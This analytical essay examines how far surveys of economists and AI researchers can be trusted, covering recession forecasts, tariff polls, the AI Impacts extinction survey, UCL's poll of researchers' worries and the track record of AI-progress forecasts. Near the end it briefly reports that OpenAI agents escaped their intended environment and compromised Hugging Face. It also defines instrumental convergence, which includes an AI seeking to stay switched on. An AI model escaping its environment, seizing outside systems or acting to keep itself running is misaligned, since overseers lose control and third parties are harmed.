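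The panel was still pessimistic in December 2022, when most of its members expected a recession to begin the following year. Between 43 and 45 economists answered each of the main questions (Clark Center, 2022). Econbrowser's *FT-IGM December Macroeconomists Survey* (2022) reports that 48 per cent picked the first half of 2023 as the most likely time for a recession to start, and those who picked the second half made up the rest of the majority. Instead, the American economy grew by between 2.5 and 3 per cent in 2023, and the committee of economists that dates American recessions declared none.

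Other forecasters made much the same mistake. The 38 economists in a Bloomberg survey put the chance of a recession in 2023 at 70 per cent, as Fox Business reported in *Is the US economy headed for a recession in 2023?* (2022). Economists in a Reuters poll put it at 60 per cent and expected the recession to be short and shallow, according to the Oman Observer's *US heading into shallow recession* (2022). Respondents to the long-running Survey of Professional Forecasters gave a 49.4 per cent chance that output would shrink in the second quarter, but it grew.

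One way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a recession as 1 and no recession as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast for 2023 | Score |
|---|---|
| 70 per cent (Bloomberg) | 0.49 |
| 60 per cent (Reuters) | 0.36 |
| 50 per cent, a coin toss | 0.25 |
| 15 per cent, roughly how often a recession has begun in any given year since 1945 | 0.02 |

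A single event proves little, because someone who gives events a 70 per cent chance should be wrong three times in ten. The surveys also don't amount to several independent failures, since their respondents were all looking at the same inflation, interest rates and bond market. Short-term yields had risen above long-term ones, which had been a good warning of recession in the past. The FT-Booth answers can't be scored this way, because respondents were asked only for the most likely starting date. An economist barely leaning towards early 2023 would have given the same answer as one who was almost certain of it.

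*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private forecast had predicted only five of them by April of the year before. Economists usually fail to predict recessions, so the false alarm of 2022 was unusual, but in both kinds of error most forecasters were wrong together. They are better at predicting growth and inflation a few quarters ahead in ordinary times, when their combined forecasts have beaten standard statistical methods.

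None of this counts much against the panel's view that tariffs raise prices. An economist can know how higher interest rates affect borrowing without being able to forecast a recession, which also depends on how much households have left in savings, how employers will react and whether a war will push up the price of oil.

### Tariffs

Economists have a poor record of stopping tariffs, even when they agree. In 1930 more than a thousand of them signed a petition against the Smoot-Hawley tariff bill, but President Herbert Hoover signed the bill anyway. In March 2018 Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. That month, no member of the Booth panel agreed that such tariffs would improve Americans' welfare. That August, more than 90 per cent of a 251-member panel of business economists thought the current tariffs and threats of more were harmful, according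 to CGTN's *Economists believe tariff policies will hurt US economy* (2018).

Biden also went against expert opinion. He kept many of the tariffs, and in September 2024 his administration raised the duties on many Chinese steel and aluminium products to 25 per cent. The panel had voted 31 to 2 against the claim that tripling the duties would do more good than harm.

Trump then went much further in his second term. In a Clark Center poll on matching other countries' trade barriers, some members wondered whether economic arguments mattered at all. Richard Schmalensee of MIT noted that threats of retaliation from Canada, China and Mexico hadn't deterred Trump. Autor thought the main restraint was a falling stock market. Consistent with that view, Trump suspended most of his new country-by-country tariffs for 90 days in April 2025 after share and bond prices fell sharply.

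Presidents may also want things the panel wasn't asked to value. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT declined to say whether tripling the metals tariffs would bring net gains, because he didn't know how to weigh widespread losses against gains for a small group of workers. Darrell Duffie of Stanford disagreed that it would, but found the implications for national security hard to include. Politicians weigh these things differently, and the workers who gain may live in a state that decides elections.

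The Clean Air Act requires EPA to explain any departure from the National Academies' findings, but no similar law requires a president who raises tariffs to respond to the Clark Center's panel.

### Brexit, and a case where economists won

In May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the *Observer* published a poll of about 600 British economists. Some 88 per cent thought that leaving the EU and its single market would probably harm growth over the next five years. Michael Gove, a leader of the Leave campaign, said the country had "had enough of experts" from organisations that kept getting things wrong. Leave won the referendum with 52 per cent of the vote.

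The economists were right about the direction. *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (Bloom and colleagues, 2025) estimates that by 2025 leaving the EU had made the British economy 6 to 8 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been. It also finds that economists' forecasts at the time were accurate over five years and too optimistic over ten.

The Treasury's short-term forecast was that a Leave vote would quickly bring on a year-long recession, but the economy kept growing. Economists understand well how trade barriers reduce trade and investment, but nobody had much basis for predicting how shoppers and firms would behave in the months after the vote. People could check the short-term forecast first, so its failure gave them a reason to doubt the sounder long-term one.

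Many Leave voters had priorities other than the economy, so the result does not show that they ignored the economists. In a large poll on referendum day, about half of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain. A voter could believe the economists' forecast and still think self-government was worth the economic loss.

It is hard to find a case in which a Clark Center poll changed a government's decision. The best-documented policy success for agreement among economists is US airline deregulation in the 1970s, which didn't involve a poll. From 1938 a federal board set American air fares and decided which airlines could fly which routes. By the 1970s economists of both left and right had concluded that this kept fares high. They could point to airlines that flew only within California or Texas, which were exempt from the federal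 rules and charged roughly half as much on some routes as regulated airlines did for similar distances. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter put an economist, Alfred Kahn, in charge of the board. Congress voted to deregulate the following year, although most of the big airlines had opposed it.

In *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk argue that the economists' agreement was essential to this result. But it wasn't enough by itself. Inflation had made cheaper fares attractive to politicians, Senator Edward Kennedy had taken up the cause, and Kahn could start loosening the rules before Congress acted. Opponents of steel tariffs had no similar advantages. The costs were spread thinly over millions of buyers, and no state served as an example the way Texas had for airfares, with untaxed steel at half the price.

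### What the AI polls asked

The Clark Center's recent polls on AI have mostly been about markets and the economy. Early in 2026, investors worried that AI would work so well that it would ruin other companies. The center's finance panel voted on whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce current share prices for firms with many white-collar employees. *A New Kind of AI Worry*, a Clark Center column about the result, described the panel as "unconvinced".

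The members gave quite different reasons, which the Clark Center published with the votes. John Campbell of Harvard thought a firm could use AI to cut costs and staff without losing value, as long as it kept its customers. Robert Stambaugh of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that in an efficient market today's prices already include what investors expect from AI. Anil Kashyap of Chicago thought there were too many scenarios to put a number on it. The statement assumed that the boom would come, so none of these reasons depended on doubting it.

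The asset manager Robeco's *Divergent* (2026) reports that nearly 60 per cent of economists in a February 2026 poll expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

The poll that someone could most easily misquote came in September. Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon dated 25 September, opens with current and former Anthropic employees who had warned that AI might wipe out humanity, and with the public attention that this brought to estimates of the probability of extinction. Weldon then leaves that subject, "whether one takes this scenario seriously or not", and turns to overpriced shares, the concentration of investment in one industry, and complicated financing. The finance panel voted only on those matters:

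- whether the AI-led boom has substantially increased how exposed the economy and the stock market are to "a single concentrated source of tail risk", meaning a small chance of a very large loss;
- whether the boom becomes substantially riskier financially when suppliers such as Nvidia help to pay for AI infrastructure.

Neither statement mentions extinction, loss of human control or any physical harm. A finance professor who thinks AI will probably kill everyone could vote the same way on both statements as one who finds the idea absurd. It would therefore be wrong to cite the result as economists' view on whether AI will cause extinction.

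A panelist could agree with the first statement without predicting a crash. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026) printed six of the panel's answers. Steve Kaplan of Chicago agreed that the boom had concentrated risk but considered the balance of risk and return extremely favourable. John Cochrane of Stanford disagreed because he thought the biggest dangers, such as war or a financial crisis, hit many industries at once. On supplier financing, Duffie agreed that money flowing between suppliers and their customers makes the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was uncertain because the lending was small beside Nvidia's cash flow. Jonathan Parker of MIT disagreed, arguing that loans from chip suppliers keep potential losses out of banks and pension funds. Harvey and Parker voted differently, but both could be right about the facts.

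The same month, 151 business economists expressed similar views in the *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) from the National Association for Business Economics (NABE). One of the survey's organisers described them as optimistic about AI and productivity but increasingly attentive to the financial risks of paying for so much infrastructure.

By December, the FT-Booth macroeconomists no longer expected a recession soon. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that when asked when the next one would start, their most common answer was 2029 or later, and that they considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause. Technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the main American share index, so a collapse in AI spending would be hard to separate from a stock market crash. Even after a recession, economists could disagree about whether the panel had named the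 right cause.

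## AI researchers' forecasts of human-level AI and extinction

The extinction figures in public debate mostly come from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. People who quote a 5 per cent median usually mean the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

### How the survey works

In 2016 and 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the survey series, and her team invited people who had recently published at either of two big machine-learning conferences. For 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to everyone whose address they could find, about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team paid respondents about $50 each.

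Someone who publishes at these conferences probably understands how current AI systems work, but that isn't evidence of skill at forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes its own respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. In 2023 each person got four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a convincing new Taylor Swift song, and estimated when AI would be able to do them. That produced about 250 answers per task. The team also wrote several versions of many questions and gave each version to a random group. If two large random groups answer very differently, the difference must come from the questions, so readers can see how strong the framing effects are, which few of the climate polls allow.

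Each respondent gives three points, for instance a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 60. To turn these into a headline date, the team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and then averages the curves year by year. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. When a field is split, the average is sensitive to small changes in who responds. Suppose half the respondents are sure that something will happen by 2035 and the other half are sure that it won't happen before 2100. The average curve then stays at 50 per cent from 2035 to 2100, and one extra respondent determines whether the headline date is 2035 or some time after 2100.

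### Two dates for much the same event

AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as being achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2023 survey, the pooled forecast was a 10 per cent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The survey asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their pooled forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

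| Wave | Respondents | Every task: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. If the definitions are taken literally, full automation can't come later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that it would come 69 years later, and the gaps were even larger in the two earlier waves.

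Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the reason, but mention some differences between the questions. People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that people don't think of when they read "every task". Also, only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

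The answer format also affects the forecasts. Some respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years, while others were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities. The first group forecast a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, and the second within 34 years.

Rewording the question of when machines will overtake people moved researchers' answer from 2047 to 2116, so they don't have a firm view of the date. Many of them probably had no date in mind and made one up when asked. Wording also changed the climate results, for instance from 93 to 78 per cent among specialists in the American Meteorological Society, but the stricter climate question made a stronger claim, whereas the AI questions asked about nearly the same thing. Quoting 2047 without 2116 makes the field's expectations sound much more settled than they are.

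Having more respondents doesn't fix this. Grace and colleagues explain that the margin of error around the forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because the sample had grown, and that individual forecasts hadn't converged.

Changes in the forecast dates between survey waves are easier to trust than the dates themselves, because the wording stayed nearly the same. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then another thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

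### What respondents said about extinction

The 2023 wave had three versions of the extinction question, and each respondent got one of them at random.

| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

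The last version got the highest answers, though it describes a narrower event than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently made the danger seem more likely. The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because people tend to give round numbers and a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

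The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Depending on the version of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. People who aren't used to probabilities may write "5 per cent" when they mean something far smaller. That could explain some of the low answers, but it is unlikely to explain answers of 10 per cent or more.

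Asked about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. A newspaper could therefore accurately report either that most AI researchers are optimistic or that many fear catastrophe.

### Who answers

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ignored an invitation to take the survey in 2023. She told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that people who get little email or are keen to be heard are more likely to reply, so the sample may lean towards junior researchers. She also objected that the survey team had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Those conferences are much smaller than the ones included, so adding them might not have moved the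 medians much, but it would have brought in people who study AI's effects on society.

About 15 per cent of those contacted took part, compared with 34 per cent in the COVID-19 poll by Vickers and colleagues. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace replies that a rate like this is normal for such a long list of invitations. That's true, but a normal response rate can still hide a bias. Her other replies are stronger:

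- The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in annoyance at the extinction questions.
- Only about 10 per cent of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, so committed safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.
- People who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5 per cent median as everyone else.
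- People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher extinction estimates, so correcting for that would make the results more alarming.

How much could self-selection matter? In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered the possibility that worried researchers were three times as likely to answer. If s is the share of respondents who are worried, and worried people are k times as likely to respond, the share in the whole field is

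s / (s + k(1 − s))

With s at 40 per cent, roughly the share of respondents who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance, and k at 3, this comes to 18 per cent. The median for the whole field would then be below 5 per cent, but nearly one researcher in five would still put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. Grace's evidence suggests that the real bias is smaller than a k of 3 implies.

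A strongly self-selected group gave very different numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a close version of the first question before the event began. They answered more than two years after the AI researchers did, following a great deal of progress in AI, so self-selection may not account for the whole difference.

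Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent those who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expected little progress in AI had less reason to make a career of it.

### Guesses without a risk analysis

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to bring doom. To answer some, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and wanted funding for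 research to assess each risk and benefit properly. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill everyone.

The complaint about assumptions matters little for the headline number. Respondents didn't have to assume that machines will surpass humans when answering the three extinction questions in the table, so a sceptic could answer zero. They did have to assume it for a separate question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, and the median for extremely bad outcomes there was also 5 per cent.

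His point about risk analysis is harder to answer, and Grace largely concedes it. She writes in the FAQ that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway. The survey disproves the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Governments also have to guess about the future when they decide whether to rush or regulate a technology, and Grace would rather they used the stated guesses of many well-informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

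Her first reason is sound, and it requires only that the survey measure opinion accurately. Her second also requires the researchers' errors to be fairly independent, because only then are many guesses more accurate than one, but AI researchers have mostly heard the same few arguments about extinction.

Her best defence against the charge of self-selection also has a cost. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as the whole sample, then campaigners didn't produce the 5 per cent figure. But it also means that many of the answers behind it came from people who had hardly considered the question. Dietterich can fairly cite that in support of his own view. (Whether anyone could give a well-grounded probability of extinction is a separate question.)

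### AI solves a famous maths problem 28 years early

Researchers' forecasts about particular tasks can be checked, and one of them was wrong by almost three decades. The December 2024 wave of the survey had more than 1,000 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. The question gave as an example the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in the same month that the survey results came out.

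The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a standing panel of computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. LEAP's *Wave 2* surveyed 277 of these experts in August and September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

Neither forecast ruled out success in 2026. To see how surprised the forecasters should have been, suppose the chance of a solution was the same every year. The probability of success within t years is then 1 − e^(−ht), where h is the yearly rate. The forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by mid-2054, about 29.5 years after the survey, so h is 0.693 / 29.5, or 0.0235. The probability of success in the 21 months to September 2026 was therefore about 4 per cent.

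| Forecast | As stated | Implied chance by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024, median | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
| LEAP, 2025, lower quartile | 30% by 2040 | 2% |
| LEAP, 2025, median | 60% by 2040 | 6% |
| LEAP, 2025, upper quartile | 81% by 2040 | 11% |

Most forecasters presumably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, so their actual estimates for 2026 were probably even lower. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, but even an expert at the optimistic end of the middle half would have been surprised.

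### Who did best

One missed forecast doesn't show that a whole profession forecasts badly, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared a longer list of forecasts with events up to October 2026. He isn't neutral, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But he also scored his own forecasts, and found that he had mostly underestimated the pace of progress. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

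| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
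| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Todd found that company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

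That ranking would have surprised many readers of the LEAP results a year earlier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) stressed that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But readers could now put too much trust in lab leaders, whose remarks are usually too vague to score like probabilities and who have products to sell. Their boldest claims, about superintelligence and economic upheaval, haven't come true yet. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now.

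Forecasters' errors were largest on maths and coding tests, and much smaller on how much people would use AI at work. Forecasts about jobs may therefore not be as far behind as those about maths.

The misses aren't independent, either. Todd attributes many of his own to giving too little weight to a speed-up in AI progress that began in 2024. Anyone who did the same would have underestimated progress on most of the list, much as forecasters looking at the same bond market all expected a recession in 2023. AI researchers haven't always erred in this direction. For 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, respondents in 2023 gave later dates than respondents had in 2016.

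Some forecasters who already expected fast progress have moved their dates even earlier. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* Todd rates as one of the most accurate forecasts, updated its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. This is a narrower milestone than high-level machine intelligence, which also covers surgery and wiring a house. Even so, their forecast implies much faster progress than the 2023 survey, which gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

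### Does a bad record on milestones discredit the extinction estimates?

Researchers who were wrong about AI's progress in maths could also be wrong about extinction, but the milestones don't show whether their extinction estimates are too high or too low. Leaving aside less capable systems, the chance that AI causes extinction is the chance that machines surpass people, multiplied by the chance of extinction if they do. The milestones are mainly evidence about whether machines will surpass people.

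For the question with no time limit, that makes little difference. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that such machines would come eventually, and who put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent, should raise it only to about 5.6 per cent on becoming certain. The difference can be larger for the version limited to 100 years. The 2116 date implies that in 2023 the chance of such machines arriving within 100 years was about even. Someone who gave those odds and also answered 5 per cent must have put the risk at 10 per cent if the machines arrived, and should double the estimate on becoming certain that they will.

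The estimated probability of extinction depends on whether people can keep very capable systems under control, which maths test scores don't measure. Faster progress might raise it by leaving less time for safety research, but AI might also speed up that research.

A track record could still help indirectly if people who forecast well in the short run also tended to agree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this in 2025, when the short-run questions from one of its earlier tournaments had reached their deadlines. It found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

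## AI researchers' stated worries and policy views

If accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show whose extinction estimate to trust, surveys of AI researchers may be more useful as a guide to what people in the field worry about and want done. A University College London (UCL) team ran a large survey for this purpose in the summer of 2024. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team writes that the answers are valuable because they show how researchers currently see the risks, not as predictions.

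### Who answered

No list of the world's AI researchers exists, so O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built their own for *What are AI researchers worried about?* They used arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They found 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Their list is broader than the AI Impacts one, which relied mainly on big machine-learning conferences. It includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and a quarter worked in the United States.

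The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts all 7,595 people who started the survey. Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed the 4,260 of them who had also ticked a consent box, about one in 23 of those invited. AI Impacts had a response rate of about 15 per cent, but it paid people and the UCL team didn't.

### What worries them most

About 87 per cent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. In an official 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57 and 28 per cent.

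The 87 per cent includes people who think the risks are as large as the benefits, so it would be wrong to call the whole group optimists. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them by their pattern of answers. About 41 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, according to a summary by O’Donovan and colleagues. That was twice as many as had a plainly positive view.

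The UCL team also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. It got 3,718 replies, read them all and sorted them into 51 categories. A reply could go into as many as three. These are some of the results:

| Worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
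| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Only about 126 people gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. The low response rate doesn't weaken this finding much. If researchers whose main worry is extinction were only a third as likely as others to reply, they would make up about 9.5 per cent of the field rather than 3.4 per cent, which is still a small minority.

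How the team sorted the replies probably matters more. One respondent feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, and the team put this under disempowerment. The AI Impacts extinction question would cover that worry, because it asks about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Alignment and control, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, is a worry about how such a disaster might start. All three categories together make up 8.4 per cent, or less if some replies went into more than one. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a lethal virus might have been counted under malicious use instead.

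So the share who were most worried about some permanent catastrophe was probably higher than 3 per cent. But no plausible regrouping makes it a majority, and O'Donovan and colleagues have good grounds to complain that public debate gives a narrow picture of what AI researchers care about. They have less support for their conclusion that those closest to the technology are more uncertain. They didn't survey the company leaders whose confidence they have in mind. On one question where they report "don't know" answers, about the use of training data, 25 per cent of the public gave that answer, compared with only 5 per cent of researchers.

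### How 3 per cent and 5 per cent can both be right

Journalists can easily present the UCL result as a refutation of the AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave extinction a 5 per cent chance. It isn't one. Imagine 100 researchers who answer both questions:

| Researchers | Chance they give extinction | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | Misinformation |
| 30 | 5% | Job losses |
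| 37 | 15% | Criminals using AI |
| 3 | 50% | Extinction |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5 per cent, and 40 of the 100 researchers put it at 10 per cent or more. But only three name extinction as their greatest worry, while the other 97 are more troubled by things they consider likely or already see happening.

Conversely, all 100 could give extinction a 0.1 per cent chance and still name it first, because nothing else would be as bad. The share who name extinction first and the probability they give it therefore don't limit each other.

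A researcher who believes in a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about another harm from AI, such as misinformation. Five per cent of the world's population is around 400 million people, and hardly any other harm from AI comes close to that, but people don't usually decide what to worry about by multiplying probabilities by deaths. The researcher may also picture extinction happening in a hundred years and misinformation affecting the next election.

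The objection has some merit, because the gap suggests that many researchers are not firmly committed to the 5 per cent estimate. AI Impacts asked everyone who completed its survey two questions about outcomes like extinction, whereas the UCL team mentioned no particular danger. Many people will give a number for extinction if asked, but don't bring up the subject themselves.

A third approach is to have people rate each danger separately. MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts assessed each AI risk under two scenarios, and the researchers concluded that catastrophic risks were far above the levels normally accepted under safety standards. This finding is also compatible with only a few experts naming extinction as their top worry, because nobody had to choose between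 extinction and job losses.

### What researchers want done

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. On that question, 43 per cent of respondents in industry and 47 per cent of academics wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator. The similarity is some evidence that those in industry weren't just defending their employers' interests.

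Another survey asked 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about the field's priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent prioritised designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.

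Opinion on speed was more divided. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten UCL respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and that 29 per cent were in favour. The 51 per cent who thought AGI was inevitable were more in favour of speed than those who didn't. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though few in either group did (5 per cent and 1 per cent). Researchers who expect very powerful AI may therefore be both more eager for it and more afraid of it, and a single question about pace won't separate these attitudes.

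The UCL paper is dated March 2026, but its survey closed on 22 July 2024, so all of these answers are older than they look. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents have since escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, after which OpenAI paused some of its work on the most capable models. Opinion in this field can change quickly, as the AI Impacts forecasts did around the launch of ChatGPT, so the 3 per cent figure is not reliable evidence of what researchers think in December 2026.

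### The November 2026 survey

More researchers now seem to want to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The article, dated 7 November, describes unease about the pace as having spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, though the UCL answers suggest that it already had by 2024.

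The two surveys don't show that opposition has risen from four in ten to more than half, because their questions measure different things. Someone who is happy with the present speed can reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting to slow down. Slowing and stopping are also very different policies, and the combined figure for the two could consist almost entirely of people who want a modest slowdown.

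Differences in who responded could easily account for the difference as well. If 55 per cent of respondents wanted to slow or stop AI development, but people with this view were twice as likely to reply, the share in the whole field would be about 38 per cent. Without knowing the sampling frame, exact wording and response rate, readers can treat the result as a hint that many researchers are uneasy, but can't use it to claim a trend or a majority of the profession.

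Even a sound majority for slowing down wouldn't mean that researchers agreed on the reasons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026) proposes surveying American and Chinese AI experts about what the risks are and how best to address each. The paper predicts contradictory answers and "no clear majority", but also predicts that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. One researcher may want a slowdown because of unemployment and another because of loss of control, and they could then disagree about when to speed up again.

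### Does scepticism come from not knowing the arguments?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics. Field also sent the survey to AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, who made up about 9 per cent of the sample.

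In the survey, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the results table gives 77), and 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to more than 100, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Their answers may have been consistent, since a person can think that campaigners exaggerate a danger and still want engineers to take it seriously. Respondents could also agree that researchers "should be concerned" without holding any view about how likely a catastrophe is.

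Field also tested whether respondents knew AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. In his results, 21 per cent knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. At least 37 per cent therefore knew something about it. His abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.

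The people who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers (0.23 squared). Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were much more worried than everyone else.

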